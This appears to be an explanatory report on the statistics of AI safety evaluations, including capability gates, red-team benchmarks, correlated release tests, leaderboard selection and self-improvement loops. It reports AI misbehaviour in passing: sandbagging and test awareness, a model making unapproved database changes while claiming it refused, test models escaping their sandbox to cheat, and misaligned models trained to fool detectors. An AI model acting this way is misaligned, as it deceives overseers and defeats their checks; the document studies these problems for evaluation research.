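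A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time fails all 30 attempts with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. Such a model may be more useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests, because someone who can make 20 attempts and recognise a success has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, argue that benchmarks understate what models can do because they usually report accuracy from a single run. A limit on the success rate per attempt therefore makes sense only with some assumption about how many attempts an attacker can make.

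### The lowest of several snapshots

Developers often test several snapshots of a model, saved at different stages of training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This gives them more evidence, but also more chances to get a reassuring result.

Suppose a developer tests four snapshots with 30 attempts each, and every snapshot has a true success rate of 5 percent. Each snapshot has a 21 percent chance of failing all 30 attempts, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.21)⁴, or 62 percent. If one does, the developer can cite only that snapshot and truthfully report zero successes in 30 attempts. Across all four snapshots, the expected result is six successes in 120 attempts, and the chance of no successes is only 0.2 percent.

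If the snapshots are equally capable, the developer should pool their results. If they may differ, using the highest score is more cautious, but it has the opposite bias. If four snapshots each succeed 1 percent of the time, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds at least once, so the highest score will usually make the model look more capable than it is. Overestimating capability is the safer mistake, though it could delay a harmless model.

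### Testing for the absence of a capability

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided statistical test. The developer assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, and may reject this assumption only if it would make so few successes unlikely, for example less than 5 percent likely. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

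With a limit of 5 percent, 30 attempts are never enough, because a model whose true rate is exactly 5 percent would still have zero successes 21 percent of the time. The table shows the smallest tests that would be enough, and how often each would clear a model whose true rate is 1 percent.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
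| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The smallest test limits false acceptances to 5 percent but rejects nearly half the models that are well below the limit. A developer who finds that rejection rate too high might start with the smallest test and extend it only when the model fails. For example, they might make 59 attempts, see one success, and make another 34 to try to meet the second row's standard. A model at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 4.8 to 7.5 percent.

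Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test that lets the developer stop early without this problem. After every attempt, the developer updates a ratio that compares how well two possible success rates explain the results so far. If the rates are 5 percent and 1 percent, each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each success divides it by 5. If the developer clears the model only when the ratio reaches 20, a model with a true rate of 5 percent or more has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, however often they check.

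In this example, a model with no successes passes after 73 attempts, and each success adds about 40 to the number required. The developer can also stop early and reject the model if it succeeds too often. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the model lacks the capability, sequential testing needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. They also adjust the test for developers who check several capabilities at once.

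Applying these methods to published results showed that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims based on their negative findings. The results would probably have been much the same if the models had been somewhat over the limit, though this doesn't mean that the models were dangerous.

### Five hundred and twenty harmless answers

The same problem is worse for rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies red-team benchmarks, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a popular one, has 520 prompts. Kaur asks how much a perfect result on a test of that size should help someone judge whether a model gives harmful answers 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent of the time.

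The odds of the higher rate change by the ratio of the probabilities that each rate gives to the result:

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their confidence in the higher rate from 50 percent to 44 percent. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent gives 520 harmless answers 59 percent of the time, so one should expect a perfect result from it.

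The factor is close to 1 partly because the two rates are close together. But even if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer, the factor would still be 0.59. The test is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates were 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 harmless answers would shift the odds by a factor of 0.07, and confidence in the higher rate would fall from 50 percent to about 7 percent. So Kaur disagrees with people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

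How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer initially considers the higher and lower harm rates equally likely. The developer should release the model only if the test results make the higher rate at most one-hundredth as likely as the lower one. If the lower rate is half the higher, this takes 915 harmless answers in a row when the higher rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent, and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. Kaur assumed these harm rates and did not measure them, so the numbers describe what a test of a given size could prove, not how dangerous any model is.

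These calculations also assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt. If a 520-prompt benchmark consists of groups of ten similar prompts, and the results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, it provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

An expert who adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers can learn more than a fixed benchmark shows. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such prompts as one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. Suppose a campaign gets harmful answers from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it gets none from a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, times their earlier value. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds that much at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign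 also gets harmful answers from 85 percent of acceptable models, getting none lowers the odds only to 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, times their earlier value.

A high success rate for an attack is therefore not enough to make its failure reassuring. The developer also needs to know how often the attack works against acceptable models. The developer can estimate how often it works against dangerous ones by trying it on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever report the results. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate that the developer reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

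### Damage that one run misses

A test that runs each task once can miss harm that occurs in only some runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. After each run, a program compared the company's database with its original state to detect harmful changes outside the task, such as deleted records or system changes made without the required approval.

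Across 2,128 runs, no model caused damage on every run of a task. The main set of results covered 13 combinations of a model and a task in which damage had occurred, and on average 80 percent of the runs in a combination caused no damage. In a second set, with three models that Khurdi had not used to develop the test, the average was 57.5 percent. That set contained only five such combinations, and Khurdi had decided in advance that a reliable estimate needed at least eight.

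More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, did so on one. But Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of its 32 runs of that task, so an auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no damage. The auditor would have needed about 18 runs to reduce that chance below 5 percent.

Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage in some runs but not others, so the results don't measure how common damage is in ordinary use. The winner's curse also affects the 80 percent figure, because it covers only combinations where damage had been seen. Each combination in the main set had eight runs. If a combination's true damage rate is 10 percent, at least one of its eight runs will show damage 57 percent of the time, and the measured rate in those cases averages 18 percent. A single run therefore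 probably misses damage in these combinations even more often than the study estimates.

### Errors that more trials don't remove

More trials reduce noise, but three other problems can make a dangerous model look harmless every time.

- Weak elicitation: the testers fail to get the model's best performance, perhaps because they use poor instructions or don't give it the right tools.
- Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging: the model does worse than it could.
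- Awareness of being tested: the model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in real use.

Awareness of being tested can lead a model to underperform deliberately, but it can also make the model more careful without any intent to hide its abilities. In either case the errors are systematic, and a bigger test can make a false acceptance more likely. Suppose a model would succeed 10 percent of the time when used by a skilled attacker but only 2 percent of the time in the developer's test, and the limit is 5 percent. If the test consists of 59 attempts and allows no successes, the model passes 30 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the one-sided test allows up to 38 successes, and the model passes nearly every time.

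Running the test on a reference model known to have the capability can reveal weak elicitation. If the test fails to bring out the capability in that model, it probably isn't good enough. This check is less useful against sandbagging, because if the reference model cooperates and the new model doesn't, the test looks more sensitive than it is.

As part of its main argument, *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that Anthropic underestimates how strong such capabilities may be and how often models recognise tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised the second concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work.

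The way testers grade a run can also introduce systematic error. In Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 70B made an unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs of one task while stating that it had refused. Testers who graded only the model's text would have counted these runs as safe refusals, and repeating the test would not have corrected the error. A comparison of databases revealed the changes.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems, where they found information that helped them cheat. Cheating raises a capability score, so it would make this kind of gate less likely to clear a model. But the break-in was better evidence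 of dangerous capability here than the test score.

### How laboratories decide

A laboratory rarely has a single number to compare with a single limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that capability thresholds can be quite abstract and that developers have to test for them with substitute tasks. For example, they can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Developers also can't run evaluations constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between tests.

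When the evidence is unclear, a laboratory can treat the model as over the limit unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biological and chemical risks two months later with ChatGPT agent. This approach places the burden of proof where Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test does, so clearing a model requires evidence that it lacks the capability. A small test with no successes may not be enough.

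That evidence is getting harder to produce. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate several-week research projects at the frontier of AI. It based this on the model's mistakes, the trend from earlier models and some extra information from Anthropic.

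Anthropic faced the same difficulty in its August report. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept rating the risk that its models would automate research and development as "low", but with less conviction than before. Its best tests made up of separate tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between new models.

As tests become less useful, developers rely more on judgement. Considering several kinds of evidence can make them less dependent on one lucky result, but it also gives them more freedom to interpret weak evidence favourably. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The claim relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing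 of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

METR's more recent reviews show how a model might cross a threshold without creating much risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the gate made a false acceptance, though not a catastrophic one, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

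Outsiders struggle to check such judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

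METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on the internal version of the report.

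If limited capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, an error in measuring capability undermines the case for safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts the argument that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, provided the evaluators have guarded against sandbagging and weak elicitation. But it advises less confidence in this argument as test results approach the threshold. The winner's curse is one reason to follow this advice, because it hardly affects the scores of models far below the threshold.

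Failing a capability gate doesn't always prevent a release either. In the cases from 2025, it led to stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a critic's complaint about the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to the critic, this version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

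### One model, tested once

A developer who built one model and tested it once might object that the winner's curse doesn't apply to them. They didn't choose the best of several results, and the test was unbiased, so it isn't obvious why anyone should think the score is too low.

The score is unbiased when averaged over all the results the test could have had. But the developer releases the model and cites its score as evidence of safety only if the model passes, and over the passing results, the model with a true rate of 5 percent has an average measured rate of only 2 percent. This happens even with a single model, because the selection is among the possible results of one test.

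The bias is a tendency across repeated uses of the same rule, so not every passing score is too low. A harmless model can succeed once by luck and still pass, in which case its score is too high. Nobody can tell from a single score how large the error was.

Confidence bounds have the same limitation. The 95 percent upper bound is too low in at most 5 percent of all tests of a given model, but it can be too low much more often among the tests that models pass. Suppose some models have a true success rate of 12 percent and the rest have a rate of 1 percent. In 30 attempts, the more capable models get zero successes 2.2 percent of the time and the others 74 percent of the time. Zero successes gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent, which is too low for any of the more capable models.

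If half the models are of each kind, the bound is wrong for about 3 percent of those that get zero successes. If 95 percent are the more capable kind, it is wrong for 36 percent with the same test. A developer with only one model still has to consider which kind it is likely to be. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. As more new models exceed a fixed limit, zero successes on the same test become weaker evidence that a model is below it.

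## A suite of tests applied to many candidate models

One round of training can produce hundreds of checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model from different stages of training or with different settings. Usually only a few are good enough to release. The developer can run a suite of tests on each checkpoint, and the common rule is that a checkpoint must pass them all. This rule can reject most of the good checkpoints, and the developer still can't tell from it how likely a passing checkpoint is to be good.

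Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how strict such a gate should be. Each candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable. It takes k tests, and the gate clears it if it passes at least r of them. All the tests are imperfect signs of the same standard. (A requirement that is mandatory in its own right needs a separate gate, because otherwise a model could fail it and still be cleared.)

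Precision is the share of cleared models that are acceptable. If the pool has B bad models for every good one, and the gate clears a share s of the good models and a share q of the bad ones, then

precision = s / (s + B × q)

In Pollanen's main example, there are 1,000 bad models and 10 good ones, so B is 100. Each test has a miss rate of 30 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. After one test, about 300 bad models and 9.5 good ones remain, so precision is only 3 percent. If models must pass eight tests with independent errors, the expected numbers fall to 0.07 bad models and 6.6 good ones, and precision reaches 99 percent.

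With a large enough suite, requiring every pass can reject many good models for little gain in precision. A gate that requires 20 passes out of 20 independent tests accepts 36 percent of the good models, while one that requires 15 accepts nearly all of them and still has a precision of 99.6 percent. Pollanen proves that a stricter gate always has higher precision in this statistical model, so a developer who looks only at precision will always require every pass. Pollanen instead recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target.

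### Tests that err together

Eight tests are enough only if their errors are independent. If one test misses a flaw, others that use similar questions or the same automated judge may well miss it too. Pollanen represents this by giving each model a hidden score on every test, the sum of a part shared by all the tests and a part specific to that test. The latent correlation is the fraction of the variance in hidden scores that comes from the shared part. For a bad model, the shared part represents how hard its flaw is for the whole suite to detect.

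With a latent correlation of 0.3, a bad model still has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test. But if it has passed one, its chance of passing another is 43 percent, and if it has passed 19, its chance of passing the twentieth is 88 percent. As with two monitors in series, the bad models that reach the later tests are mostly the ones that are hard to catch.

The table shows how many tests a developer needs if models must pass all of them.

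| Latent correlation | Tests for 90% precision | Tests for 99% precision | Good models kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the gate reaches 99 percent precision but rejects more than nine in ten good models. Adding tests can't solve this, because every extra test a model must pass rejects a few more good ones.

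More lenient gates also become less precise as the correlation rises. With 80 independent tests, a gate can reach 99 percent precision by requiring only 41 passes. At a correlation of 0.1 it must require 64, and at 0.3 it must require all 80 and accepts 28 percent of the good models. At 0.5, no rule based on the number of passes reaches 99 percent precision with 80 tests.

Correlation doesn't always make tests less useful. Pollanen gives an artificial example in which members of one group pass either both of two tests or neither, while members of the other group pass exactly one. The developer learns nothing from either test alone but can separate the groups perfectly using both. The figures in the table therefore depend on one model of correlation, as well as on assumed error rates. Pollanen calculated these figures and did not measure any real release gate.

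### Five hundred checkpoints and twelve tests

Pollanen also works through a case with 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are acceptable, and a suite of 12 tests with the same error rates as before. The developer assumes a latent correlation of 0.2 but hasn't measured it.

| Passes required | True correlation | Good models cleared | Bad models cleared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% |
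| 11 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 40% |

Even if the developer is right about the correlation, no gate with these 12 tests reaches 99 percent precision. If the true correlation is 0.4, requiring all 12 passes gives a precision of 62 percent instead of the 94 percent the developer expects. That drop is larger than the one from relaxing the gate by one test if the developer's assumption were correct. A developer who assumed that the tests were independent would be even further off, calculating a precision of 99.995 percent.

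The developer may not notice the mistake from the gate's results. About 11 checkpoints pass on average instead of 7, which they could easily take as a sign that training went well. Running the same suite again wouldn't help much if the errors are systematic.

To estimate the correlation, the developer has to measure it separately among models already known to be good and models already known to be bad. Public leaderboards are a poor substitute because they mix strong models, which do well on most tests, with weak ones, which do badly. Scores across such a mix can be highly correlated even if the tests miss different flaws. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the correlation. Reaching 99 percent precision here by requiring a model to pass every test takes 22 tests if the correlation is 0.2 and 216 if it is 0.4.

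### A certificate from labelled models

A developer with enough labelled models doesn't need to assume anything about the correlation. In Pollanen's procedure, the developer first fixes the suite and a shortlist of possible gates, then runs the suite on new samples of good and bad models and counts how many of each kind pass each gate. Exact binomial bounds turn these counts into an upper limit on q and a lower limit on s, and putting both limits into the precision formula gives a lower limit on precision. The developer divides the allowed chance of error among all the bounds, so the guarantee holds for whichever gate they pick from those on the shortlist that meet the target.

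This is difficult because it takes so many bad models. If there are 100 bad models for every good one, a gate that passes 30 percent of the good models can pass at most about 1 in 33,000 bad ones to reach 99 percent precision. To show this with 95 percent confidence and a shortlist of 20 gates, the developer needs about 221,000 bad models, none of which may pass. The shortlist accounts for less than half of that number, since a single gate fixed in advance would still require about 122,000. If the gates on the shortlist pass only 9.7 percent of the good models, the developer needs about 682,000 bad models.

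No developer is likely to have that many. Checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so they don't automatically count as independent examples, and the sample must resemble the models the gate will later be used on. A lower target, such as 90 percent precision, is more realistic. Certifying a single gate at that level takes about 2,700 bad models if there are 49 bad models for every good one and the gate keeps at least 60 percent of the good ones.

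Even then, the certificate doesn't cover a winner the developer picks from the cleared models, because it concerns a candidate drawn from the pool before testing, and picking a winner is another selection. For example, suppose 1 percent of cleared models are bad, but the bad ones always do best on the benchmark used for the final choice. If 50 models are cleared independently, the winner has a 39 percent chance of being bad.

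Choosing at random which cleared model to release doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee. If one training run yields 98 cleared models, all good, and another yields two, both bad, then 98 percent of the cleared models are good. But if the developer releases one model from each run, half of the released models are bad.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, provides a well-documented case of many candidates and one published score. The site lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,900 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference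 version, one developer tested 27 variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

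LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but someone who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that error. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

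The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differed. In its own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points.

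LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more important point that the disputed simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If a developer tests 27 variants and one is truly better, choosing it is a good use of the leaderboard. Only the part of the gain due to luck is overstatement. Singh and colleagues' proof that the highest score is biased has the same limitation. It shows that the best of several scores is higher on average than a typical one, which would be true even if the scores contained no luck. Their experiment with identical copies is better evidence, though it covers only one pair.

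LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release. If a score combines old and new votes, the bias shrinks gradually, and halving it takes as many new votes as old ones. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several private variants, but it marks the released model's score as preliminary until there are enough new votes.

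A leaderboard's top score can be too high even without private testing. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that sampling luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate the inflation at 0.9 points for two models tied at 79.2 percent. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

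Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so luck raises the best score among them less than it would among independent models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the best of 27 related variants needs about the same lead over a rival to be convincing as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent models depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, which outsiders can't observe.

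Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases on another leaderboard where a model ranked just above one from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden selection. Accounting for hidden variants can therefore change the verdict only in the other three.

### Selecting on a test and training against it

A developer can also change a model so that it does better on the test. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena team said that Meta had customised the Llama 4 version on Arena's leaderboard to appeal to human voters. The team added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

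Singh and colleagues tested how much training on a leaderboard's own data can raise scores. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. It is still evidence that training can raise a test score much more than it raises general ability.

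MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, applies this distinction to tests for misalignment. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass the developer's test. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen idea, discards it if it fails, and tries another. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Getting a model that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

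The developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training would then probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. The test would miss nearly 100 percent of misaligned models, compared with 10 percent under selection. Because nearly every model would pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10 percent.

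MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But the first person to succeed may have looked up the translation if you announced the sentence and the prize on a poster.

The argument assumes that the developer draws new models at random. As MacDermott acknowledges, real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, which can gradually fit the models to the test. Yang and Chen also exclude this case from their guarantee. MacDermott thinks the problem is much smaller than with direct training. That seems plausible, but the size of the problem depends on how often the developer uses the test.

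Selection also can't make up for a bad test or a very low base rate. If 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. MacDermott suggests combining several independent tests. Ten tests of this quality would raise the chance to 91 percent for a model that passed them all, but Pollanen's calculations show how much of that gain could disappear if the tests tend to miss the same models.

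One commenter objected that the training ideas are probably correlated as well, since alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that almost none do. In the extreme case, either every idea works, which has a 10 percent chance, or none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will get an aligned model only 10 percent of the time, the same as without testing. MacDermott replied that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but expects such a mix even if alignment is fairly easy.

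A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the claim that training against a test is always worse. As in Kaur's calculations, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by a ratio, in this case the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Training against the test usually lowers this ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would be better off. The reply suggests that such a gain is most likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the right answers and its values are still forming.

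Cost is another reason to train against the test. A developer who can afford only one or two large training runs can't keep discarding models, so the chance that the first one is aligned matters most. The reply recommends using good tests on smaller, disposable runs to learn which training ideas work, instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and cites the fairly good behaviour of current language models as a hopeful sign.

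The reply is right that neither approach is always better, but nobody in this exchange measured how much training changes the base rate or the miss rate. A developer who trains against a test can no longer rely on the miss rate measured beforehand. Keeping some tests out of training helps only if they catch different flaws from the tests used in training. If a reserved test tends to miss the same models as the one used in training, its miss rate may rise too.

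## Systems that keep a change to themselves when it scores better

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. A language model reads its current instructions and a few questions it got wrong, then writes several new versions. The system scores each version on a small test set, keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version, and repeats the process. Other systems apply the same rule to changes in their tools, memory or program code.

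The threshold at this gate is the current version's score. That version usually got its place by winning an earlier round, so its score is probably too high as well. Most systems also reuse the same test questions in every round, so the luck that helped a version win stays in its score.

Litao Hu and Yutong Tang measured these effects in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They mostly had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The model wrote four rewrites per round. To measure the instructions' true quality, the researchers scored them on 600 items that the loop never used. The scores measure accuracy, but a loop that scored safety the same way would have the same problem.

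### Most rewrites make the system worse

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helps. On TREC, 75 to 100 percent of first-round rewrites did better than the original on the held-out items. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Using a stronger model to write the rewrites made little difference.

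Small test sets can't reliably distinguish good rewrites from bad ones. Noise alone gives the measured difference between a rewrite and the current version a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 questions, and 1 to 3 points with 256.

Hu and Tang apply the earlier formula for picking the best of a group to the rewrites' measured gains within a round. With four rewrites,

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of measured gains × 1.03

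Luck in the current version's score raises or lowers all four measured gains equally, so it doesn't affect which rewrite ranks first. It also averages to zero on fresh questions.

For example, suppose the rewrites' true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the noise in each rewrite's score has a standard deviation of 6.8 points on a 16-question test. The highest-scoring of four rewrites then looks, on average, 4.9 points better than it is. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 1.7 points and the overstatement to 0.4. If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the overstatement with 16 questions is 6.9 points, and the winner is on average only 0.15 points better than the average rewrite.

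The formula covers the best rewrite whether or not the system accepts it. When most rewrites are harmful, the overstatement is larger among accepted ones. Hu and Tang allowed for this when they compared the model's predictions with 72 changes that loops had accepted in their first round. With 16 questions, these changes overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they overstated them by 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The averages match closely partly because errors cancelled out. The prediction for Banking77 with 16 questions was about six points too low, and the one for the smaller model on TREC was four points too high.

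### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting their main study. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of 20 rounds for each. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool of questions, so the size of the test set affected only the scoring. The table shows the results of keeping any change that scored better. "Excess" is the final score minus held-out accuracy, and "real gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy since the start, both in percentage points.

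| Model and task | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance.

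The larger test set also led to better instructions on TREC for both models. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On Banking77, scores in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy hardly changed. An inflated score is therefore of little use in judging whether the loop is working. With 16 questions, scores were about as inflated on TREC, where the instructions had improved a lot, as on GSM8K, where they had barely improved.

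A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already competent. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the main study's because Hu and Tang had planned only four of these runs and added the other four after seeing the results.

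### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two widely used programs for improving instructions. GEPA has a model reflect on its failures and rewrite the instruction. It reuses one validation set throughout and returns the version that scores best on it. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points.

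| Program and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
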